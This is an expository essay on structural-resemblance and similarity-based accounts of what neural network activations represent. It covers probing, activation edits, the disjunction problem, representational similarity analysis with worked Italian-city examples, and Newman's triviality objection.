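# Structural resemblance as an account of what neural networks represent, and its use in interpretability

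## What it means for a network to represent something

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, as a dot on a map stands for a town. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it stands for the content. Researchers routinely describe some of the internal states of neural networks as representing a horse, a noun or the location of a city. Structural-resemblance theories try to explain what makes such a description true. They hold that internal states represent part of the world because the relations among those states mirror the relations among the things represented. On a map, for example, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between towns, even though the dots don't look like towns.

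What a network represents is of practical interest in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inside of trained networks to explain their behaviour. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that the language model BERT wrongly marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model representing "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation is true or false only if there is a fact about what the model represented. It would be empty in the weaker sense of "representation" also used in machine learning, which covers any internal state of a network.

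### Activations, probes and edits

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes the standard design, in which each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A unit's output on a given input is its activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector. Each such vector is a point in activation space, which has one dimension per unit.

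Suppose a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, processes sentences about northern Italy. One of its layers has only two units, though real layers have thousands. The layer's activations are (1, 2) at the word "Turin", (2, 3) at "Milan" and (4, 5) at "Venice". These numbers are invented, but the three cities do lie roughly on a line from west to east, with Milan about 125 km from Turin and Venice about 245 km beyond Milan.

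A probe is a small model trained to read a property off a network's activations. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up. For distance from Turin, the rule "subtract 1 from the first unit's activation and multiply by 120 km" gives 0, 120 and 360 km for the three cities, which is nearly right. A successful probe must also work on cities that were not in its training data.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, treats the training of a probe as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a property Z and activations h,

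I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below that remaining uncertainty, so, as Harding explains, a low loss guarantees a minimum of mutual information. If half of a set of cities lie east of Milan, H(Z) for "east of Milan or not" is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

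A good probe shows that the information is present. It does not show that the rest of the network does anything with it. To find that out, researchers edit the activations while the network runs and watch what happens to the output. Say the model has to state how far Milan is from Turin:

- Ablation removes information. A researcher might replace each city's vector with the average of all three, so that later layers cannot tell the cities apart. If the answers get worse, the later layers depended on something in those vectors.
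- Steering adds a chosen vector. Adding (2, 2) to Milan's (2, 3) gives (4, 5), and if later layers read distance off this line, the answer should move from about 120 km to about 360.
- Patching copies in activations from another run, here the vector that the word "Venice" produced.

With two units, steering and patching produce the same activations. In a real layer, patching also copies whatever other information the layer carries about Venice, such as its canals. Other edits have this problem to some degree, because one vector carries information about many properties. Harding's example is BERT choosing "waves" over "wave" after "The man with the children". Its activations may carry both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An edit meant to remove number may also damage the information about structure, in which case a changed answer doesn't show which of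 the two the model was using.

Static word embeddings, an older technique, give each word one fixed vector, computed from which words occur near which in a large body of text. "Turin" has the same vector in a sentence about trains as in one about the Turin Shroud, whereas a language model's activations at that word vary with the sentence. A static embedding does not process context, so if its vectors for the three cities line up from west to east, the order must come from the habits of writers, who may, for example, tend to mention neighbouring cities together.

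### Why correlation is not enough

Probes measure information, but Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a state can carry information about something without representing it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink. Mutual information is also symmetric, so if a network's activations carry information about Milan's location, the location carries just as much information about the activations. Yet Milan does not represent the network. Yetman therefore also requires that the system be able to exploit the information, and that the state play a causal part in robust behaviour towards the thing represented, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.

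Those conditions deal with the ink, but they do less to explain how a representation can be wrong. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) think most interpretability work leaves this problem unaddressed. The piece is a dialogue on the forum LessWrong between an AI alignment researcher, who posts as johnswentworth, and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Someone might look out of a window at night, see a cow and take it for a horse. The cow has set off their "horse" state. But if a state means whatever makes it fire, this one means "horse or cow at night", and they have made no mistake, because the animal is a horse or a cow at night. The same reasoning applies to any other mistake, so on this definition a state can never be wrong.

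Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to Jerry Fodor's 1984 work and gives the example of someone mistaking a fox for a dog. The entry also gives reasons why the problem isn't solved by counting only what triggers the state under normal conditions, in good light and at a sensible distance. In good light, the image on the retina triggers the state as reliably as the animal does, so this restriction gives no reason to prefer the animal as the content. And a state that only horses trigger in good light might mean "horse in good light", which leaves open what it means in the dark.

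An interpretability researcher who collects the images that activate a candidate "horse" vector might find horses, plus a few cows in the dark. She will probably call the vector polysemantic, the field's word for a state that responds to several unrelated things, but it may represent only horses, in a network that sometimes mistakes a cow for one. She can't tell which is true from the activating images alone, however many she collects.

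The repair that johnswentworth and Petersen discuss is called teleosemantics. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* credits Ruth Millikan and David Papineau with introducing it in the mid-1980s. It starts from biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why creatures with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. In the same way, an activation vector represents horses if training optimised it to fire when horses are present, and it malfunctions when it fires at a cow. A researcher who accepts this has to study the selection pressures in training as well as the finished network. johnswentworth says that teleosemantics, unlike correlational methods, at least addresses error, but does not claim that it is the right solution.

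Defining what a component represents by what it was selected or trained to do also has problems. A frog snaps at flies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the possibility that evolution selected the frog's eye for detecting black dots, which were flies often enough. Selection would have had the same result under either description. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objected that if none of a creature's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never worked against a detector firing at one, so the creature's evolutionary history gives no reason to call the firing a malfunction. Another doubted that training puts pressure on any single component, since a network could recognise objects perfectly with a large enough set of strangely mixed detectors. It is also unclear which function is relevant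 for a language model. Petersen remarks that a model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next word well. Harding adds that current models are pre-trained and then tuned, with different objectives at each stage.

The commenters proposed instead that the "horse" state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would show. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. If the observer had expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" would be the correct reading of the state. Some theorists quantify this idea as a divergence between two probability distributions. The test doesn't require a history of training, and it suits networks well. For example, an image generator that removes noise, given a noisy picture of a cow at night, will either fill in a horse or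 not. Harding's criterion is similar: a state is incorrect when it leads later processing to treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

The proposal assumes that one can trace a bad prediction back to the state. Yetman describes a traveller who reliably gets lost while holding an accurate map whose compass rose points the wrong way. The failure comes from how the traveller uses the map. Likewise, a network's bad prediction may come from later layers that process a correct state wrongly, and only edits to the activations can help distinguish this from an error in the state itself.

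### Structural correspondence

All of these proposals try to explain what a single state stands for, whereas structural-resemblance theories begin with a set of states and the relations among them. In an early example from neuroscience, the layout of the brain area for touch preserves some of the spatial organisation of the body (Poldrack, 2020, *The physics of representation*). The resemblance need not be in physical layout, though. Place cells in the hippocampus each respond most strongly when an animal is in a particular location, but neighbouring cells do not necessarily respond to neighbouring locations. In artificial networks, too, the relevant relations are usually between points in activation space, and a unit's position in its layer does not matter.

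The definition runs as follows. Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and W a set of external things with a relation S among them. A structural correspondence is a mapping f from V to W such that, for any states a, b and c in V,

R(a, b, c) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b), f(c)) holds.

The relations here have three places, but any number will do.

In the Italian example, let f map (1, 2) to Turin, (2, 3) to Milan and (4, 5) to Venice, and let both relations be "the second lies between the first and the third". The correspondence holds because (2, 3) lies between the other two points and Milan lies between the other two cities. It fails if Turin and Milan are swapped, because Turin does not lie between Milan and Venice. It still holds if Turin and Venice are swapped, since betweenness is the same in both directions. Fewer mappings pass when they have to preserve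 more relations, and a more demanding relation, "the second is nearer to the first than to the third", rules out the mapping with Turin and Venice swapped. The point (2, 3) is about 1.4 units from (1, 2) and 2.8 from (4, 5), which fits the original mapping because Milan is nearer to Turin than to Venice. In the swapped mapping, Milan would have to be nearer to Venice, which it is not.

A map can be wrong in parts and still be a map of a particular place, because its correct parts still match that place. If the vector for Milan moved to (5, 6), beyond Venice, while the vectors for several dozen other Italian cities stayed in their correct positions, the network would still have a map of Italy, but with an error in it. There would be no reason to say that the Milan vector now represents some other town.

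Errors in a representation can go unnoticed if they do not affect the task. Yetman considers a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence that the whole structure is accurate, and a researcher has to test the relations that the task does not use.

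Resemblance alone also doesn't determine what the map represents. In Dennis Stampe's example, cited in the encyclopedia entry on causal theories, a photograph of one of two identical twins looks equally like both, but it is a picture of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera. Similarly, the three vectors above match the years 1900, 1910 and 1930 as well as they match three Italian cities. This is an instance of the triviality objection, which the philosopher Nicholas Shea answers by looking at how training shaped the system's use of the structure.

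Applying these theories to a network raises two questions. The first is what to measure. Versions of the theory differ on whether it should be the distances among activations, the effect of editing them, or how the network responds when something in the modelled world changes. The second is how to tell whether a network has captured causal structure or only surface statistics. Texts that mention rain tend to mention umbrellas, and a model can use that association to predict either word from the other. A model with the causal structure would also correctly predict that if everyone in a town opened an umbrella on a dry day, the chance of rain would stay the same.

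## Representation as a match between patterns of similarity

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the mind represents objects by preserving the similarities among them. They argued that the inner state for a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash. They called this a second-order isomorphism, in which the similarities among internal states match the similarities among the things represented. In a first-order isomorphism, a single state would itself resemble its object, as a square patch of active neurons would resemble a square.

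Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on the shapes of 15 US states, which form 105 pairs. Participants ranked the pairs by similarity of shape, once from the names alone and once from the outlines. The two rankings were almost the same, and both depended on visible properties of the outlines. The relations among people's memories of the shapes therefore roughly matched the relations among the shapes themselves. The experiment did not show what form the memories took, since a participant who remembered verbal descriptions ("a rectangle", "has a panhandle") could have produced much the same ranking as one who pictured the outlines. The theory allows for both, because it makes no claim about what the individual memories are like.

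There is no true scale of similarity for US states against which to check people's rankings. Cutzu and Edelman (1996), in *Faithful representation of similarities among three-dimensional shapes in human vision*, avoided this problem by generating shapes on a computer from a few adjustable parameters, so they knew how far apart any two shapes were. The layout of the shapes they recovered from people's responses resembled the shapes' layout in parameter space. People are also often better at judging how similar two shapes are than at perceiving the shapes themselves, as we would expect if the visual system preserves relations among objects without copying the objects.

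Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance when there are many items. Twenty items have 190 distances among them, and moving one item changes 19 of them. A researcher who accepts the theory should therefore present a network with a large set of items, measure the distances among the resulting activations, and compare them with the distances among the items themselves.

### Comparing networks that have different units

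The philosopher Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks in 1989. On his view, what a network's state represents depends on its position in activation space, and nearby states represent similar things. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists some psychological findings that this view would explain. People largely agree about which things are similar. They recognise a word faster after a related one, such as "nurse" after "doctor". They also treat some members of a category as more typical than others, which makes sense if the point for a robin lies near the middle of the region for birds and the point for a penguin lies near its edge.

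Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who named the view state-space semantics, attacked it in 1992. They pointed out that Churchland could call two concepts similar only if they lay in the same space. Two people's spaces would be the same only if their dimensions had the same meanings, but the theory was meant to explain what makes meanings the same. For example, if one artificial network has three units in a layer and another has fifty, no unit in the first has an obvious counterpart in the second, so it isn't clear what it would mean for both to be in the same state.

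Fodor and Lepore also objected that the view makes meaning holistic. If the content of each state depends on its relations to all the others, what someone means by "dog" depends partly on what they mean by "lightbulb". If two people differed in any one concept, they would then differ in all of them, and Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication and language learning impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell accept that content depends on relations but deny that this prevents comparing content across networks. They compute the distance between every pair of points in each of two networks' activation spaces, then correlate the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of units because the calculation uses only the distances. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole space leaves its distances unchanged, and stretching it evenly leaves the correlation unchanged. The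 correlation also allows for degrees of similarity, which partly answers the worry about holism. Two people's concepts of a dog can differ slightly and still be very similar, which may be enough for them to talk about dogs.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method by training small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were 12 measurements of light at different wavelengths. They encoded these measurements in three ways, as if for species with different senses: as decimal numbers, as strings of binary digits, and as bumps of activity spread over five units. A fourth encoding replaced the measurements with a serial number from 001 to 627. Five networks learned each encoding from different random starting weights. Every network had three hidden units, which are the units between input and output.

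Hidden-layer distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks trained on the same encoding. The correlations still exceeded 0.8 across the three encodings based on measurements, and were somewhat lower between those networks and the ones trained on serial numbers. In a second experiment, networks with different numbers of hidden units also developed similar structures.

Some of this agreement came from the inputs. The decimal and bump encodings already had a correlation of nearly 1 before training. But the binary encoding had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those two, and the serial numbers had almost no correlation with any of the others, so in these cases training brought the networks closer together. Training also gave all the networks the same five labels to produce, and a network that separated the samples into five groups could do fairly well on this measure even if the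 arrangement within each group was arbitrary.

The method also requires knowing which point in one network to pair with which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell can pair the points because they presented the same colour sample to both networks. A critic can therefore say that the causal link from the sample to the activation determines what the state represents, and that the distances only confirm it. A defender of Churchland can answer that the causal link identifies the point, while the distances explain why the network treats that sample as a kind of red. On this defence, similarity is only part of an account of content.

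### How representational similarity analysis works

Neuroscientists run into the problem of mismatched units when they compare a model with a brain, because they don't know which unit to pair with which cell, or with which small volume of a brain scan. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, also avoid it by comparing distances. Their method, RSA, has since spread to research on language models. It has four steps:

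1. Present the same items to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each item produces. One of the "systems" can also be a set of measurements of the world, such as the locations of cities.
2. For each system, make a table of the distances between all pairs of items. Common choices are the straight-line distance and the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
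3. Correlate the two tables. Many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which asks only whether the pairs come in the same order from nearest to farthest.
4. Shuffle the item labels in one table, correlate again, and repeat. The share of labellings that do at least as well as the correct one is the p-value.

The two-unit layer from the previous section has activations (1, 2) for Turin, (2, 3) for Milan and (4, 5) for Venice. If we add Rome, with invented activations (6, 2), the four cities make six pairs.

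| Pair | Distance on the ground | Rank | Distance in activation space | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin–Milan | 125 km | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Milan–Venice | 245 km | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Turin–Venice | 365 km | 3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Venice–Rome | 395 km | 4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Milan–Rome | 475 km | 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Turin–Rome | 525 km | 6 | 5.0 | 6 |

One pair is out by two ranks and two pairs are out by one. With d for the difference in rank and m for the number of pairs, the formula gives

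ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.83.

To see whether 0.83 is high, a researcher can assign the four vectors to the four cities in all 4! = 24 possible ways and compute ρ for each. The correct assignment scores highest, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. The runner-up, with ρ = 0.60, reverses the order of the cities, so that Turin gets Rome's vector and Milan gets Venice's.

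That is also the lowest p-value that four items can give, because they allow only 24 labellings. Even perfect agreement between the ranks would have given 1/24, or about 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Five items allow 120 labellings and a minimum of about 0.008, and six allow 720 and a minimum of about 0.0014. With larger sets, researchers try a random sample of several thousand labellings.

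The shuffling has to apply to the cities and not to the six distances separately, because the distances are not independent. If Rome's vector moves, all three distances to Rome change. A standard significance test that treated the six distances as independent observations would overstate the evidence.

### Similarity structure in language models

RSA has given some support to the idea that language models mirror relations in the world even though they learn from text. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the positions of the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports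 that Abdou and colleagues found modest but statistically significant matches with both of their methods of analysis. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, even though the models had never received an image. Other researchers have found correspondences between activations and the locations of places and the dates of events.

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for a match between two sets of states inside the same model. They worked mainly with gemma-2-2b, a small model from 2024, and asked whether it arranges phrases such as "icy water" and "boiling water" in the same way as the temperatures 1 °C and 100 °C. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over texts that did not. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and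 the texts about temperatures contained none of the water words.

They then applied RSA to what they call moves, the differences between the vectors for two concepts in one domain. The move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. Suppose the move from icy to boiling water is more like the move from cold to hot than like the one from cool to warm. If the two domains have the same arrangement, the move from 1 to 100 °C should also be more like the move from 8 to 55 °C than like the one from 15 to 35 °C. Subtracting one vector from another removes what the two concepts share, so a move between two kinds of water should contain less about water in general and more about temperature.

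With 18 water words and 49 moves, the rank correlation in one of the middle layers was 0.62. Shuffled labels produced an average correlation of 0.31, and only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41. The average is well above zero because two moves that start or end at the same concept are similar under any labelling. Comparing 0.62 with zero would therefore greatly overstate the match, but 0.62 is still far above the range for shuffled labels (p ≤ 0.0002). Results for Fahrenheit were similar. Cowley and colleagues found the match in every layer they tested. The correlation was 0.56 in the first layer and peaked at 0.65 in layer 5.

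The match does not appear to come from a single "warmer" direction in activation space that both domains share. Corresponding moves had an average cosine of only 0.07, so they were almost at right angles. Cowley and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many candidate features, and listed the 20 features that most distinguished each concept. The lists for "boiling water" and "100 °C" had no features in common. Someone who looked only for shared directions or features would have concluded that the model stores the two concepts separately.

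One weakness in the evidence is that the vectors for numerical temperatures were not very good at steering the model towards those temperatures. At layer 10, which gave the correlation of 0.62, only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5 out of 2 when another model rated the steered text. But the match remained significant when Cowley and colleagues removed the words with the weakest vectors, up to 40% of them for Celsius and 20% for Fahrenheit. They also found the match in two newer and larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

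Another difference from the colour study is that both tables of distances here come from inside the model, whereas CIELAB describes colours as people see them. The only link to actual temperatures is the researchers' decision to pair "boiling water" with 100 °C. The result shows that the model organises related domains in similar ways internally. Without an independent reason to think that the vectors for numbers stand for temperatures, it does not support the claim that the model represents the temperature of water.

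Cowley and colleagues ran the same test on three common English metaphors: arguments as war ("attack" and "criticise"), ideas as food ("digest" and "comprehend") and importance as size ("tiny" and "negligible"). The texts used the words for war and food only in their literal senses. All three metaphors passed the permutation test in each of the four layers of gemma-2-2b that the researchers examined. The corresponding moves were again at wide angles to each other. For size and importance, however, the average cosine was about 0.23 at layer 10, so a shared direction may account for some of that match.

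The evidence for the metaphor of ideas as food was weaker. At layer 10, the result was no longer significant when the researchers removed one pair whose vector failed to steer the model, and in OLMo the metaphor passed in only two layers of four. A further test compared five professions by role, matching doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm, for example. Only two of the ten pairs of professions passed. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, higher than the figure for water and temperature, but about 15% of the shuffled labellings did at least as well. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together in activation space, so other similarities obscure the analogy. They also allow that the model may treat professions differently.

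### Whether separately trained networks converge

If the distances inside a network reflect the structure of the world, networks that learn separately about the same world should arrive at similar distances. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a strong claim of this kind in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. Part of their evidence was that the stronger a language model was, the more an item's nearest neighbours in that model overlapped with its nearest neighbours in image models.

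In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić published a correction showing that the usual measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores, even when the networks have nothing in common. When they removed this effect with a permutation test, most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement about close neighbours remained. Cowley and colleagues think this fits their own results, because nothing requires a model to place two unrelated concepts at any particular distance from each other, so different models may do it differently. They predict that concepts that are far apart but related, such as war and argument, will have similar arrangements in different models, but they have not tested this.

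Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 participants to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar scenes lay close together, and to do the same with captions describing the photographs. The distances in the two arrangements, averaged over all participants, had a rank correlation of 0.78. The average correlation between individuals was only 0.16. Averaging removes real differences between people as well as random placement errors, so neither figure measures how similar two people's structures are.

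Simkova and colleagues also compared two kinds of image network that differed only in their training. Networks trained to predict a language model's vector for the caption matched people's arrangements better than networks trained to name the categories in the scene. The researchers take their results to show that concepts reflect stable relations in the external world. But the participants had all spent their lives seeing such scenes and talking about them, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from a common language.

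### Confounded items and competing measures

Two systems can have the same pattern of distances for different reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues think this explains some of the contradictory findings in comparisons between deep networks and primate visual systems. Researchers making these comparisons have inferred from RSA scores that two systems work in similar ways, but the inference can fail when different properties of the items vary together.

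Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents how far north Italian cities are. Southern cities tend to be warmer, so a network that represented only average temperature would also match latitude well. The permutation test would not reveal this, because shuffling the cities breaks the network's match with both temperature and latitude. A low p-value is evidence against coincidence, but it doesn't show which property the network responds to.

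Researchers usually address this by choosing items that separate the two properties. Genoa is in the north but has a mild coastal climate, and Potenza is in the south but high in the mountains. If the network places Genoa with the southern cities and Potenza with the northern ones, it is probably responding to temperature. A researcher can also build a table of distances for each candidate property and see which better matches the network's distances. Both methods work only for confounds someone has thought of, and a language model's training text contains many properties that vary together.

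The results on water words are open to a similar doubt. Shuffling the temperatures shows that the right order fits better than the wrong ones, but not that temperatures fit better than another ordered scale, such as prices from 1 to 100 dollars. If prices matched the water words equally well, the model might just arrange anything that runs from low to high in a similar way.

Williams describes a confound that applies to language models in particular. A model's activations may match the relations among colours only because they match the relations among colour words in text, which mirror the relations among the colours. RSA would give the same score in either case, so Williams also asks for evidence that the model exploits the correspondence.

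The choice of measure can also change the result. When Cowley and colleagues compared concept vectors instead of the differences between them, they still found the matches for temperature and for size and importance, but in gemma-2-2b the other two metaphors no longer passed in any layer. They take this as evidence that the model encodes those two analogies in the differences between concepts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to RSA in machine learning, uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. Cowley and colleagues used ranks because, when concepts are far apart, the size of the cosine distance between them no longer tracks the difference in meaning, but the order of the distances still does.

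Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that the standard method, which compares distances pair by pair, cannot capture the shape of a representational space. For example, two networks might both arrange the days of the week in a ring, but one might bunch the working days together while the other spaces them evenly. Many of the distances would differ, but the days would form a ring in the same order in both networks. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose a version of RSA that gives more weight to this kind of structure, partly so that noise and individual quirks affect the comparison less.

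A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that different measures test for different relations, and that two networks may well share some and not others. But then "the network mirrors the similarities in its domain" is not a definite claim until someone specifies which similarities and how to measure them. There also has to be a criterion for choosing the right relations. The best one is probably whether the rest of the network responds to them, and a table of distances does not contain that information.

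Choe (2002), in *Second Order Isomorphism*, raises a version of this problem for Shepard and Chipman's original theory. The similarity between two brain states has no effect on anything unless some process compares them. If a higher area of the brain does the comparing, the result is another state that something else has to interpret. Choe avoids this regress by treating a relation as a connection through which one state triggers another.

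In Choe's example, an imaginary creature has learned which fruits, colours and words go together. When it encounters an apple, an orange and the word "red", activity spreads along the learned connections until the cell for the word "orange" fires, although it has not heard that word. In effect, the creature has completed the analogy "apple is to orange as 'red' is to what?" Choe admits that the creature would give the same answer if it encountered only the orange, so the example needs a further mechanism to do more than complete a pattern.

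Choe's point implies that two matching arrangements in a language model are of no use to the model unless some later computation relates one to the other. Cowley and colleagues suspect that models represent related domains in similar arrangements because this makes the domains easy to compare. They acknowledge that their correlations cannot establish this, and that showing that a model ever makes the comparison would require evidence about its internal circuits.

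## Representation as a correspondence that the system uses

If any relation among internal states counts, a match with some part of the world is easy to find and means very little. The mathematician Max Newman made this triviality objection in 1928, and most structural theories now include an answer to it.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitches, for instance, we can infer that their physical causes also form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Two systems share a structure, in Newman's sense, only if a structural correspondence pairs their members one to one. But we can define relations that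 give any collection whatever structure we like, provided it has the right number of members.

Three objects are enough to show this. Imagine an eastbound train that stops only at Turin, Milan and Venice. The relation "is the stop just before" holds between Turin and Milan and between Milan and Venice, and between no other pair. Now take a spoon, a stone and a shoe, and define a relation R by listing the pairs for which it holds:

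R = {(spoon, stone), (stone, shoe)}.

Let f map the spoon to Turin, the stone to Milan and the shoe to Venice. Then R(a, b) holds exactly when f(a) is the stop just before f(b), so the three objects correspond structurally to the railway line. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations. Any two-place relation among three things in the world matches one of these 512, so the only fact about the spoon, the stone and the shoe that matters is that there are three of them.

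Newman argues that it doesn't help to exclude relations like R that are only lists, which he calls fictitious. Call the three objects a, α and β, and suppose we want a structure in which a is related to α and β, but they are not related to each other. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces that structure, and it is not just a list of pairs. Newman's own example has four objects, and he points out that a similar device works for any number. A defender of Russell also can't count only the important relations, because if we know nothing about the relations except which objects they connect, we have no grounds for calling one more important than another. Newman concludes that Russell must allow that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time.

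A researcher studying a network is in a better position than Russell's perceiver because she can inspect the activations and choose the relation before she looks for a match. If she chooses distance, the distances between activations may not match the distances between cities, and for most of the shuffled labellings in the previous section they did not. Newman's argument applies in full only when she can choose the relation or the mapping after seeing the target, as some interpretability methods allow.

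In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) thinks that a claim of matching structure only makes sense if both sides already have a structure. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions have different orders, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions. Someone could reorder the fractions to match the whole numbers, but that wouldn't show that the two have the same order. Isaac also wants a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that sets it up. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for instance, knew from the anatomy of the eye and its connections that a cat's visual cortex must somehow map the scene in front of it. They discovered which features it maps by accident, when a slide pushed too far into a projector moved an edge across the cat's field of view and a cell fired.

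In a language model, the mechanism is training on text. Isaac's conditions therefore help to rule out coincidence, but the model may still mirror only the text, as with the colour words.

### What it takes to use a correspondence

Most structural theorists also require that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that it relies on the correspondence to do something. Their standard example is the rat's place cells. Cells for adjacent places have strong excitatory connections and tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. Before a rat runs along a path, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they will during the run. Shea supposes that the rat compares such sequences and picks the shortest, and several models of route planning work similarly. If this is right, the rat finds short routes because joint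 activity corresponds to nearness, and a rat with scrambled connections would take detours. Neuroscientists have observed the sequences, but it is still a hypothesis that rats use them to choose routes.

Shea contrasts this with an imaginary case in which someone's neurons, which differ slightly in colour, can be paired with objects around them so that the differences in hue mirror some relation among the objects. The colours would not represent anything, however exact the correspondence, because no process in the brain responds to them. The same point answers Newman. The relation R between the spoon, the stone and the shoe exists, but no system does anything because of it.

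Theorists disagree about what else representation requires. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, suggests that they are often answering different questions: what makes a state a representation at all, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another.

In 1989, Robert Cummins located the correspondence in how one computational state leads to another. Facchin writes this as o = f(i, s), where an input i and a current state s produce a new state o. If s corresponds to a shop's stock, i to the goods sold and f to subtraction, the computation simulates what happens in the shop. In 1996, Cummins turned to map-like structures and used resemblance to explain what a representation is about. A researcher following the 1989 account would compare changes in a network's states with changes in the world, while one following the 1996 account would compare the arrangement of the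 network's states with an arrangement in the world.

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie gave a more rigorous definition of structural similarity in 2004, and also used it to explain content. They require that the system interpret the structure, whereas others speak of exploiting it. Paweł Gładziejewski asks instead what makes something a representation at all, and lists four conditions that an ordinary map meets. The map is structurally similar to its target, its user relies on the similarity to act, it still works when nothing currently connects it to the target, and the user can discover that it is wrong. Shea adds that some component must respond to the relations among the internal states, and uses the system's history to decide what counts as success.

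*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) defines exploitation precisely by treating similarity as a cause of success. It uses James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, Y would change under an intervention on X that affects Y only through X. Here X is the degree of similarity between the internal structure and its target, and Y is the degree of success at a task, such as how often a rat finds food in a maze without landmarks. A system exploits the similarity if raising X raises Y and lowering X lowers Y.

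Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect this to hold only within limits. A very detailed internal map would take too much time and computation to use, and a statistical model that fits its past data too closely makes worse predictions about new data. Past a certain point, a closer match may make no difference or even do harm, so finding no gain from improving an already good match does not show that the match is irrelevant.

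The degree of similarity depends on both the internal structure and its target, so an experimenter can change it by altering either one. She could disrupt the rat's place cells or rearrange the maze. Disrupting the cells might harm the rat's performance in other ways, for instance by making it slower to learn. Rearranging the maze leaves the rat's brain as it was, but she would have to make sure the new maze was no harder than the old one.

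### What a language model is trying to get right

Williams divides exploitation into two conditions and asks whether language models could meet them. One, causal sensitivity, requires that later processing depend on the internal relation itself. Replacing Milan's vector might show that later layers use that vector, but not that they use its distance from Turin's. Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity to relations in an experiment where adding one vector turned the names of many countries into the names of their capitals. But each relation needs its own test, because a model that responds to the difference between two vectors may not respond to distances in general.

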